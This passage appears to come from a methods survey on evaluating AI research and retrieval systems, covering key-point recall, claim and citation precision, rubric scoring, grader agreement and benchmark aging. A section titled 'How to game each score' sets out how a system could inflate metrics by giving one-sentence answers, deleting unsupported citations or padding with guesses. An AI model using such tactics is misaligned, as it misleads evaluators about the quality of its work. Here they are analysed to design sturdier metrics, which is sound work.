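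Closed-book tests are at least as necessary for open-ended questions. A model trained on a lot of text about teenagers and social media can write a reasonable answer without searching and earn many of the points. Evaluators should grade closed-book answers with the same criteria and publish both scores. They should avoid discarding every question that a model answers well from memory, because that is another failure filter. Using only recent questions avoids the problem for a while, but the collection must then be recent too.

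### How a collection ages

A frozen collection slowly diverges from the web, and an evaluator has to decide when to replace it. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to old questions when the documents change. They used 203 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow about LangChain, a software library for building applications with language models, and collected the documentation and code of ten related projects as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025.

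LangChain's own files shrank by 67% in that year, but the newer collection still supported every key point for 202 of the 203 questions. Much of the material had spread to other projects, and LangChain's share of the supporting documents fell from 50.9% in 2024 to 24.8% in 2025. If the researchers had collected only LangChain's files, many more questions might have lost their support.

The researchers also ranked 14 retrieval models on both versions. Since 14 models make 91 pairs, the Kendall correlations between the two rankings show how many pairs changed order:

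| Measure | Kendall correlation | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents in the first 50 results | 0.978 | 1 of 91 |
| Relevance and variety of the first ten results | 0.846 | 7 of 91 |
| Share of key points that the first 20 results support | 0.692 | 14 of 91 |

The last measure was the least stable, and it matters most for open-ended answers because they need to cover several points. The two rankings also agree partly because Kuissi and colleagues had a language model judge the documents again in 2025. If they had applied the 2024 judgments to the 2025 documents, most new material would have counted as irrelevant.

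The study tested whether the new documents still supported the key points of the old answers, but not whether those answers were still the best ones. Software advice can go out of date while the old instructions remain online. A similar problem led Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues to drop a question about how many times Margaret Atwood had been shortlisted for the Booker Prize. The stored answer was five, but their collection included documents about a later shortlisting. When evaluators refresh a collection, they should check the answers and grading criteria as well as the relevance judgments.

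### Open-ended answers and the order of search results

Most of these findings about answers come from short-answer tests, including the short-answer half of *SAGE* and all of *CMASS* and *LiveBrowseComp*. A missing page can turn a correct short answer into a wrong one, but an open-ended answer may lose only one of its points. Partial credit also changes the gaps between systems. On DeepSearchQA, Sol led Gemma by 52 points when only complete lists counted as correct, and by 40 points when incomplete lists without errors also counted. Closed-book scores and coverage gaps should matter for both kinds of question, but their effects on scores and rankings may differ.

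Open-ended tasks have less direct evidence. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for research tasks and evaluated it on six benchmarks, using one simulated search service for all the systems. They report that the results were consistent with live web search. This is encouraging, but three of the six benchmarks are exam-style tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the choice of search tool probably matters less. The trained model's leads on two research benchmarks were also small, at 3.8 and 3.2 points, and some models' scores moved by more than that in Bosse and colleagues' comparison of live and frozen search. General agreement between stored and live search therefore doesn't establish that a close ranking would stay the same.

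When the evidence on a question conflicts, the order of the search results matters even if the collection is complete. Suppose a collection holds ten studies, five that link social media to poor mental health and five that find no link. An agent that reads only the first four results could see just one side. Its report may cite each study accurately and still misrepresent the collection.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this effect by scoring each document from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. They compared the average score of all available documents with the average of those an agent read. In one test, two language models searched for studies on 200 medical questions. The researchers put supporting studies first in some runs and opposing studies first in others. This change in order moved the average score of the studies the models read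 by 0.24.

The effect was larger when a public research agent, Open Deep Research, searched for evidence on 36 debate topics. The average direction of its first two documents differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of the runs, the direction of those documents (positive, neutral or negative) differed from that of the full set. The early documents also influenced the later search, and by the fourth round the agent was writing different queries in 64% of the paired runs.

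Xiao and colleagues propose a way to estimate the direction of the full set from what an agent read. Before the search, a model predicts the score of every available document. The method then compares predictions with actual scores for the documents that the agent opened:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{m} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\, p_t\, s_t}$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average predicted score of all $N$ documents, and $Y_t$ and $m_t$ are the actual and predicted scores of the document opened in round $t$. The agent chose that document with probability $p_t$ and was still searching in that round with probability $s_t$. It searched for $T$ rounds out of a possible $K$. Dividing by the probabilities gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to open. The researchers use only part of this correction because it is erratic in short searches.

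For the public agent, the method reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. Most of the improvement came from the predictions, which alone had an error of 0.24. The method requires a list of all the documents and the probability of each choice. An evaluator can record these with a fixed collection and a purpose-built search tool, but usually not with a commercial product.

The corrected estimate can't show how much the order of results influenced an agent, because the method is designed to give the same estimate for every order. To measure that influence, an evaluator has to run the agent again with a different order. For a contested question, the evaluator could run the agent with the retriever's normal ranking, with supporting documents first and with opposing documents first, then compare the three answers. Putting all the documents from one side first is an extreme test, so the differences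 will probably be larger than in ordinary use. Xiao and colleagues measured only what the agents read. An agent that notices its sources are one-sided could still write a balanced answer, and grading the three answers would show whether it did.

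## Grading by key points, claims and citations

Graders can replace the single reference answer with a list of key points that a good answer should contain. TREC assessors graded answers to definition questions this way in 2003 and called the key points "nuggets".

### Making the list

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the method for TREC's Retrieval-Augmented Generation track, in which systems search a fixed collection and write answers with citations. Their software, AutoNuggetizer, builds the list in four steps:

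1. It gathers the documents that a person or a model has judged at least related to the question.
2. GPT-4o works through them and keeps updating a list of at most 30 key points of one to 12 words each, removing duplicates as it goes.
3. GPT-4o labels each key point "vital" (a good answer must contain it) or "okay" (useful but not essential).
4. The software keeps the 20 most important key points.

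*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 four models each drafted a list and GPT-4.1 merged the drafts. Merging makes the list less dependent on any one model's draft.

People can also edit the automatic draft or write the list themselves. NIST's assessors took about an hour per question to edit a draft and about two and a half hours to write a list from scratch. The edited and handwritten lists each averaged about 14 key points, compared with about 18 for the automatic drafts.

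Key points can also come from existing answers. *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to extract about three per question from accepted answers on Stack Overflow. An evaluator could also pool several systems' answers, extract their points and check them against sources. This might reveal good points that the document search missed, but it would favor the systems in the pool.

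For LiveResearchBench, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write a checklist from the question itself, and experts then reviewed the checklist. One item asks whether a report gives the market size for 2024 and 2025. Any figure would pass, which allows for different answers, but someone must check separately that the figure is right.

### Scoring an answer against the list

The grader decides whether the answer contains each key point fully, partly or not at all. With half credit for partial matches, key point recall is

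$$\text{key point recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

where $N$ is the number of key points and $s_i$ is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. TREC's main score is stricter. It gives nothing for partial support and counts only the vital key points.

Ning and colleagues also compute a contradiction rate. If $d_i$ is 1 when the answer conflicts with key point $i$ and 0 otherwise, the rate is

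$$\text{contradiction rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

The choice of key-point list and scoring rule can greatly change an answer's score. Pradeep and colleagues show one answer to the question "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", with five key points from an automatic list and five from a human-edited one. GPT-4o marked the answer against the automatic list, and an assessor against the edited list.

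| Scoring rule | Automatic list | Edited list |
|---|---|---|
| All key points, half credit for partial support | 60% | 20% |
| All key points, no credit for partial support | 40% | 20% |
| Vital key points only, no credit for partial support | 50% | 100% |

The edited list has separate key points for the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors. The answer missed all three, which lowers its score when every key point counts. The assessor marked only one of the list's five key points as vital, and the answer contained it.

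TREC's 2025 evaluation added a more lenient score, based on dividing each question into subtopics. A subtopic counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its key points. The best hand-graded system covered 70% of the subtopics but only 39% of the vital key points.

### How well automatic grading agrees with assessors

Pradeep and colleagues compared AutoNuggetizer with NIST's assessors on 45 runs (TREC's term for sets of answers) from the 2024 track. When assessors edited the lists and marked the answers, the human and fully automatic rankings of the runs had a Kendall correlation of 0.89, which means about 6% of pairs of runs were in opposite order in the two rankings. When assessors also wrote the lists, the correlation was 0.73, or about 14% of pairs, though that comparison covered only 20 questions.

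Agreement was much weaker on individual questions. With edited lists, the average correlation was 0.49, so about a quarter of pairs changed order on a typical question. The correlation rose to 0.66 when the model used the assessors' lists and only marked the answers. This suggests having people write or edit one list per question and a model mark every answer.

The 2025 results also support using automatic grading to rank systems. Assessors hand-graded 20 runs on 22 questions. Excluding ties, fully automatic grading ordered 15 of 182 pairs of runs differently from the hand grades. Automatic marking with human-edited lists did so for 14 of 185 pairs, so the editing hardly improved the overall ranking.

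The scores themselves are less comparable. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors, marking 27% of key points as fully supported on the same edited lists where they marked 36%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was more lenient and scored all 20 hand-graded runs higher than the assessors did, by about nine points on average. Changing the grading model can therefore make systems appear to improve or decline.

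The newest results, from 2026, show how much scores depend on the list of key points. GPT-6.1 Sol marked answers to 25 questions against both hand-written and automatic lists. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for the team's seven runs and the track median, and *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for one run. The table shows the share of vital key points that each run fully covered.

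| Run | Hand-written list | Automatic list |
|---|---|---|
| brief-hybrid (Zendel and colleagues) | 69% | 64% |
| facets (Zendel and colleagues) | 63% | 39% |
| owa-glm5 (Zendel and colleagues) | 55% | 29% |
| facetrag (Zendel and colleagues) | 46% | 14% |
| DMLabRAGMerge (Irankhah and colleagues) | 46% | 8% |
| Median of all runs in the track | 49% | 16% |

The hand-written and automatic lists rank these five runs in almost the same order, but brief-hybrid leads facets by 6 points on the hand-written lists and by 25 on the automatic ones. The automatic scores make the weaker systems look far worse than the hand-written lists do.

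Zendel and colleagues suggest that automatic lists may favor long answers. Within a question, the correlation between length and coverage averaged 0.72 with the automatic lists, compared with 0.42 on an earlier batch of 17 questions with human-written criteria. But length can't fully explain the scores, because DMLabRAGMerge averaged 996 words, more than any of Zendel and colleagues' runs, and scored only 8%.

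### Checking the answer's claims

Key point recall measures what an answer leaves out, but it doesn't penalize invented claims. Evaluators therefore add the opposite check. They split the answer into separate claims, look for a source that supports each one, and calculate

$$\text{claim precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

In 2023, Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced FActScore, an influential form of claim-based grading that measures what percentage of the individual facts in machine-written biographies are supported by Wikipedia.

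How the grader splits an answer can affect its score. The sentence "Ice floats because it is less dense than water, and icebergs are made of frozen seawater" contains one true claim and one false one, since icebergs break off from glaciers. A grader who checks each claim separately would mark one of the two as supported, while a grader who marks whole sentences might give the sentence half credit or, under a strict rule, reject it entirely.

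Models that check for support tend to find it in places where people don't. In a TREC collection from 2024, a model labelled which documents supported which key points. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) reports that the model found about 90% of the links that people accepted, but that people rejected about 31% of the links it proposed.

### Checking the citations

An answer can make a claim that one document supports well but cite a different document. According to Chaganti's *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao, Yen and colleagues, introduced the claim-level measures of citation precision and recall that later work builds on.

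TREC's version works on sentences. Let $w(s,d)$ be 1 if cited document $d$ fully supports sentence $s$, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it supports none of it. Then

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(s,d)\in C} w(s,d)$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} r_s$$

where $C$ is the set of all pairs of a sentence and a document it cites, $n$ is the number of sentences in the answer and $r_s$ is the average of $w(s,d)$ over the documents that sentence $s$ cites. For a sentence with no citation, $r_s$ is 0. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of an answer with three sentences, in which one citation gives partial support, another gives full support and the last sentence has no citation. Precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, and recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.50.

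Other evaluations define "citation recall" differently. Ning and colleagues use it for the share of claims with any citation, sound or not, which would be 0.67 in this example. Chaganti uses it for the share of an expected set of sources that the answer cites. Published citation recall scores are comparable only if they share a definition.

Automatic citation checks also give higher scores than human assessors do. In TREC's 2025 evaluation, assessors and the open model GPT-OSS 120B both checked the first document that each sentence cited. They ranked the systems similarly, but the model scored them higher. It gave the run with the most vital key points a citation precision of 50%, while the assessors gave it 36%.

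### A worked example

Suppose the question is why ice floats, and the list has eight key points, three of them vital.

| Key point | Vital? | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ice is less dense than liquid water | Yes | Yes |
| Hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in ice in an open structure | Yes | Yes |
| A floating object displaces its own weight of water | Yes | No |
| Water expands by about 9% when it freezes | No | Yes |
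| About nine-tenths of a floating piece of ice is underwater | No | Yes |
| Most substances are denser as solids than as liquids | No | Yes |
| Fresh water is densest at about 4°C | No | Contradicted |
| Floating ice insulates the water below it | No | No |

The answer covers five of the eight key points, so its recall is 5/8, or 62.5%. Its recall of vital key points is 2/3, or 67%. It contradicts one key point by stating that fresh water is densest at 0°C, so its contradiction rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. If it had partly explained displacement, half credit would raise its overall recall to 5.5/8, or 69%.

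The grader then splits the answer into twelve claims. The sources support nine of them: the five key points and four extra facts. They contradict the claim about 0°C and don't mention the other two, one of which is that some kinds of ice formed at very high pressure sink in water. Claim precision is 9/12, or 75%.

Ten of the claims have one citation each. Eight of these citations fully support their claims, one gives partial support and one gives none, so citation precision is 8.5/10, or 85%. If each claim counts as one sentence, citation recall is 8.5/12, or 71%.

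### How to game each score

The table shows what happens to the scores if a system changes its answer to please the grader.

| Version of the answer | Key point recall | Claim precision | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 75% | 85% | 71% |
| Only "ice is less dense than liquid water", with a sound citation | 12.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Original without the citation that gives no support | 62.5% | 75% | 94% | 71% |
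| Original plus 18 guesses without citations, of which the sources support six and two cover missing key points | 87.5% | 50% | 85% | 28% |

A one-sentence answer gets full marks on three of the scores, and short answers also avoid contradictions. When Ning and colleagues tested each system with its usual search engine, Search-o1, which writes short answers, had the lowest contradiction rate, at 0.34%, but covered only 29% of the key points. Perplexity's deep research system had a contradiction rate of 1.12% and covered 72.5% of the key points.

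Real systems can also score well on citations while leaving out most of the vital key points. The TREC 2025 run with the best hand-graded citations, no-llm-refined, scored 84% for both citation precision and recall but covered only 6% of the vital key points, the least of the 20 hand-graded runs. The run that covered the most, 39%, had a citation precision of 36%.

Irankhah and colleagues used a model to delete citations that it judged to give no support. This raised their own estimate of citation precision from 72.5% to 92.6%, while citation recall stayed at 73.1%. About 24% of the sentences in their submitted answers had no citation. A reader who saw only the precision score would think the answers had become much better sourced, though their text was the same.

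Combining the scores makes them harder to game. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a separate evaluation of machine-written reports, in which a key point counts only if the report also supports it with a citation. The final score is the harmonic mean of key point coverage and sentence support. In the ice example, the harmonic mean of 62.5% recall and 75% claim precision is 68%, compared with 22% for the one-sentence answer.

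Chaganti instead multiplies the share of cited claims that their sources support by the share of expected sources that the answer cites. He tested a small language model that writes research briefs, either giving it the expected papers or making it find papers itself. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each paper, the sources supported 58% of its cited claims in both cases, so that measure alone would not have distinguished the two sets of briefs. But the model cited 60% of the expected papers when it received them and 40% when it had to find papers, and the combined scores were 0.33 and 0.22.

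A length cap limits padding if it is tight enough that each extra claim takes space from another. In the table, two of the 18 guesses covered a new key point, while five of the 12 original claims covered one. If the cap allows about 12 claims, replacing original claims with guesses would probably lower recall. TREC's limit was 400 words in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 it was 1,024 words, and longer answers still tended to cover more key points. Evaluators should therefore choose a cap close to the length that users want and report each system's average length alongside its scores.

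### Valid points and true claims that earn nothing

A list of key points can omit valid ones that its makers did not find. FreshStack's key points come from one accepted answer, so a reply that solves the same programming problem in another way may score zero. The method then has the same weakness as a single reference answer, even though the grader checks ideas instead of words.

Many sentences in machine-written reports match no key point. In the RAGTIME evaluation, assessors checked 24,399 report sentences, and only 9,485 (39%) mentioned one. The rest probably include introductions, background and padding, but they may also include good points that nobody listed. To find these, an evaluator can have an expert read a random sample of supported claims that match no key point. If the expert adds any key points to the list, the grader should mark every system's answers again.

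Some key points should have more than one accepted answer. RAGTIME gave full credit for a key point if the report included any of its accepted answers. An evaluator could use the same rule for a question about why a policy failed, so that an answer with one well-supported explanation doesn't lose points for leaving out a rival one.

Requiring sources to support every key point can also change which questions remain in a benchmark. *FreshStack* first dropped questions for which it found no relevant document, an average of 11.8%, and then those with at least one unsupported key point, an average of 34.2%. *AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026) kept only the 331 of Ning and colleagues' research questions that had supporting documents in its smaller collection. Like the download rule in BrowseComp-Plus, these rules may remove broad questions more often than narrow ones.

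Claim precision has a similar problem because a true claim may be missing from the sources. In the example, the claim that some kinds of ice sink is correct, but it lowers the score as much as an invented fact would. This happens more often when a stored collection has gaps. Graders should record "unsupported" and "contradicted" separately, then look for outside evidence on a sample of the unsupported claims. A supported claim can also be false if the source is wrong, so checking several independent sources is safer than checking one.

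None of these scores measures whether an answer is clear or well organized. On a question about school safety in the 2026 track, Zendel and colleagues' run sol-research-first covered 75% of the vital points and won six of its 14 comparisons with other answers. Their run owa-glm5 covered 25%, but assessors preferred its answer in 13 of 14 comparisons.

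## Writing a rubric and scoring with it

A rubric can reward clarity and organization, which key point scores leave out, and deduct points for mistakes. For the earlier question about what research published by June 30, 2026 shows about social media and teenagers' mental health, with parents as the readers, a short rubric might have four criteria.

| Points | Criterion | Does the answer meet it? |
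|---|---|---|
| +5 | Names a study that supports its main conclusion | Yes |
| +3 | Explains that a link between heavy use and poor mental health does not prove that use is the cause | No |
| +2 | Explains every statistical term it uses | Yes |
| −4 | Claims that social media affects all teenagers in the same way | Yes |

Meeting a negative criterion means making the mistake it describes. The usual score is the points earned divided by the maximum positive points, with negative totals set to zero:

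$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i \max(w_i, 0)}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The answer in the table earns 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 of the 10 positive points, so it scores 30%. An answer that met only the last two criteria would total −2 points and score 0%.

Setting negative totals to zero raises averages. If a system gets 100% on one question and −40% on another, its average is 30% without this rule and 50% with it. The rule keeps one very bad answer from cancelling out a good one, but it gives useless and harmful answers the same score of zero. Where harm matters, evaluators should also report how often each system meets a negative criterion.

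### Writing and reviewing the criteria

Each criterion should test one thing. If a criterion is "names a recent study and explains its limits," the grader has no clear way to score an answer that does only one of these. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, calls single-requirement criteria "atomic" and also asks that most readers agree on whether an answer meets them. Readers would disagree on whether an answer "is well balanced," but they would probably agree on whether it "describes at least one study that found no harm."

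A criterion also has to make sense without the question. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) and *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues) give the grading model only the answer and one criterion, so it can apply "gives 2023 as the publication year" but not "gives the right publication year".

Each criterion's points reflect a judgment of its importance. PRBench gives 8 to 10 points for essential criteria, 4 to 7 for important ones and −4 to −7 for significant errors. Tkachenko and colleagues use 5, 3 and 1. They also advise against basic criteria that any existing model would meet. Leaving these out reduces the grading work but lowers scores. If two answers earn 7 and 5 points out of 10, and both get 2 of those points from an easy criterion, removing it lowers their scores from 70% and 50% to 63% and 38%.

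Open-ended questions need criteria that accept more than one route to a good answer. One expert might conclude that social media's average effect is small, and another that heavy users suffer most. If the rubric awards 5 points for each conclusion as well as its 3-point and 2-point criteria, the maximum is 15, and an otherwise perfect answer that argues for one conclusion gets 10/15, or 67%. The writer could put the two conclusions in a group and count only the better one:

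$$\text{points for the group} = \max(\text{points for conclusion 1},\ \text{points for conclusion 2})$$

The maximum is then 10, and either expert's answer can score 100%.

*SoK* (2026), a study of how to grade open-text legal answers, recommends separate paths for alternative solutions and credit for arguments rather than bare results. It also recommends judging later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision, so that one early mistake isn't penalized repeatedly. *QED-Nano* (2026) trains a small model to prove theorems. When a proof uses a valid method that the rubric's writer did not foresee, the grader matches each step to the criterion with the same logical role and awards that criterion's points. This is more flexible than listing alternative solutions in advance, but it depends on the grader recognizing the match.

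A second expert should review the criteria before anyone grades with them. In PRBench, an independent expert marked "agree" or "disagree" for each criterion. ProfBench's reviewers also checked each criterion, and two more experts later regraded 1,127 pairs, each consisting of an answer and a criterion. Their agreement was 0.912 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the criteria are clear, but they could still require things that a good answer doesn't need.

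### HealthBench and its agreement with physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to 5,000 health conversations, using 48,562 distinct criteria written by physicians, or nearly ten per conversation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) write that HealthBench's criteria range from medical accuracy to tone and that some are negative. The grading model decides whether the answer meets each criterion without being given the criterion's point value.

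To check the grading, HealthBench's developers collected 60,896 physician judgments on 29,511 cases, each pairing an answer with one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The grading model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with agreement ranging from 55% to 75% in both comparisons.

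The grading model, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that uses the same measure, defines macro F1 as the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Raw agreement would be misleading because physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of their judgments but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

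These agreement figures cover only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, so they are weaker evidence about the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for causes of disagreement. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. Clearer questions would help, though missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

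### FrontierScience and the seven-point threshold

Some benchmarks convert points into a pass or a fail. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 public research problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Scientists designed each problem to take a PhD researcher at least three to five hours, and at least two other experts reviewed it. Each rubric has ten points, some for intermediate reasoning, and an answer needs seven to pass. In the first results, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for the best score, with 25% of answers passing.

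This threshold can turn a small change in points into a large change in the pass rate. The table gives invented scores for three systems.

| System | Points on ten questions | Average points | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6, 5, 3, 2 | 5.9 | 20% |
| B | 9, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2 | 6.1 | 60% |
| C | 9, 8, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6, 5, 6, 6 | 6.6 | 20% |

B's pass rate triples even though it gains only half a point on four questions. C improves much more than B, but its pass rate stays the same because the answers that improved still score below the threshold. In general, if every answer gains $\delta$ points, the pass rate rises by the share of answers that previously scored at least $7-\delta$ but less than 7.

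Grading errors have the same effect. Some FrontierScience criteria award half points, so a grader who is half a point more generous on A's four borderline answers would also raise its pass rate to 60%. But the threshold makes the pass rate less sensitive to errors on answers that score far from seven points. For example, a perfect answer still passes if the grader wrongly withholds three points. Pass rates also make sense when a partial solution is useless. Since neither number can be calculated from the other, evaluators should report both the pass rate and the average points.

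The developers discarded or heavily modified questions on which OpenAI's internal models scored highly. Like the failure filters described earlier, this probably lowers those models' scores relative to others, and Wang, Lin and colleagues warn of this bias.

### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

A grading model can read the whole rubric at once or take it in pieces. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five methods:

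- **Single rubric:** the model reads the question, the answer and the full rubric, then gives one grade.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the model checks each required item in a separate call, and the evaluator adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits a general rubric into smaller criteria, and software tunes their weights on artificial examples.
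- **Prompt optimization:** a program called DSPy tunes the grading instructions on artificial examples.

The researchers tested these methods with five models on school essays (PERSUADE), written biology answers (BioTAQ), attempts by AI agents to order DNA (TwistDNA) and responses to harmful requests (HarmBench). Experts had already graded every answer. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert grade as a percentage of the grading scale, so lower is better. The researchers used a list of items for BioTAQ and TwistDNA, and decomposition for PERSUADE and HarmBench.

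| Benchmark | Single rubric | List of items or decomposition | Metaprompting | Prompt optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| BioTAQ | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| TwistDNA | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| HarmBench | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. For small models or many criteria, they suggest trying the list of items and comparing it with the single rubric. The list of items cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%. They also advise validating any grader against subject experts before using it.

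The report's main finding is that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker grading models, such as Prometheus, which was built on an older base model. That range does not measure the single rubric's advantage over the other four methods. With GPT-4.1, the single rubric had a negligible advantage over decomposition and metaprompting on essays, but on HarmBench it was at least 13 points better than every other method tested. On essays, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric also came about 3 points closer to the experts than three administrative assistants did.

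None of the five models in the study is current or a reasoning model. The study also measured only the accuracy of the final grade. An evaluator who wants to know which criteria an answer failed may still prefer separate verdicts, even if the total is slightly less accurate. The poor results for decomposition come from criteria that a model derived from a general rubric, and may not apply to criteria that experts wrote for one question.

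### What Autorubric and ExecRubrics add

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents free software that grades each criterion in a separate call and records a reason for every verdict. Criteria can have yes-or-no answers, ordered levels or unordered categories. The software can also combine verdicts from several grading models.

It allows a verdict of "cannot assess", and the evaluator decides how to count it. Suppose the grader can't assess the 3-point criterion in the opening example. Skipping the criterion takes its points off the maximum, so the answer scores 3/7, or 43%. Treating it as unmet leaves the score at 30%.

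Rao and Callison-Burch also tested whether the grading model changes the result. They scored three research systems on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI with 931 weighted criteria. The table includes the scores the benchmark's developers got with an older grading model.

| System | Graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Graded by Gemini 3 Flash | Original grading by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
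| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2% | 81.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0% | 77.1% | 70.3% |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% | 44.1% |

The newer graders ranked the systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The older grader put OpenAI's system narrowly ahead. All the graders used the same rubrics, so sharing a rubric does not make scores from different grading models interchangeable.

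*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) replaces the grading model with a Python program. A language model translates the criteria into the program once, and the program scores every answer. The program can include rules that a simple sum of points can't express. For example, if a patient is allergic to penicillin, it can reward alternatives to penicillin and penalize an unqualified recommendation of amoxicillin.

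The researchers measured how often each method gave the better of two answers the higher score. Guessing would succeed about half the time.

| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality (arguments) | HelpSteer (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 chooses, with no rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen3 30B applies written criteria | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Best of nine program variants | 53% | 91% | 75% |

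The fastest set of programs ran about 192 times faster than the Qwen grader. The comparison favors the programs, though, because the researchers picked the best of nine variants for each benchmark after seeing the results. On HealthBench, the programs were barely better than guessing. The rubrics there used a few general criteria, such as accuracy, instead of the specific criteria HealthBench provides for each conversation.

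A program that checks wording can miss a valid answer that is worded unexpectedly, and systems could learn to pass its checks without answering well. For open-ended questions, it seems safer to have a grading model judge each criterion and to use code only to combine the results, for example by taking the highest score among several accepted approaches.

### Criteria that exclude valid answers

Rubrics can bring back the problem of the single reference answer. If an expert's own answer about teenagers cites a particular study, the expert may write a criterion that requires that study, even though another would support the same conclusion. An equally good answer that cites the other study then loses points.

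*Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026) describes an engineering course where an AI grader used yes-or-no questions that followed the solution taught in lectures. Valid methods that nobody had anticipated accounted for 13.2% of the grading discrepancies.

Models also write criteria that ask for too much. *C2* (2026) trained a small model to write rubrics that separate good answers from bad ones. In a blind check of 80 rubrics from before training and 80 from after, the share with requirements beyond the scope of the question rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. That is a difference of only five rubrics and may be chance, but training could plausibly cause it, because an extra requirement is an easy way to separate two answers that both do what the user asked.

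An evaluator can detect the problem by asking several experts to answer the question without seeing the rubric. Other experts then judge the answers, and the grader scores them with the rubric. If an answer the experts consider excellent scores low, a reviewer should check whether a good answer must meet each criterion it failed.

A cheaper check is to have language models look for mismatches between the task and the grading. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*) did this for benchmarks of scientific data analysis. They found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that several rounds of human review had missed, and its creators confirmed all of them. Auditing 50 tasks in another benchmark with five models cost less than $15. The method needs tasks with a well-defined output, so it may find fewer faults in rubrics for open-ended questions.

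Another remedy is to grade each answer with two rubrics. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) used a fixed rubric and a flexible one that credits uncommon methods, then kept the higher score. This matched teaching assistants' grades better than using one rubric. But when either rubric is too generous, keeping the higher score preserves its mistake.

Evaluators can also rely more on negative criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes a method that counts errors, since mistakes are often easier to list than all possible good answers. For example, no good answer invents a study, whatever its conclusion. But a blank answer contains no errors, so a rubric with only negative criteria can't penalize it, and it would score 100% under Autorubric's formula for such rubrics.

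### Rubrics that favor their writer's relatives

Language models can write rubrics cheaply, but their criteria may favor traits typical of their own model family. Wang, Jung and colleagues point to DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini then scored more than 97% on each of the benchmark's four scales, far ahead of every other model. The scores can't show whether Gemini was the best model or just the best at matching its own criteria and reference answers.

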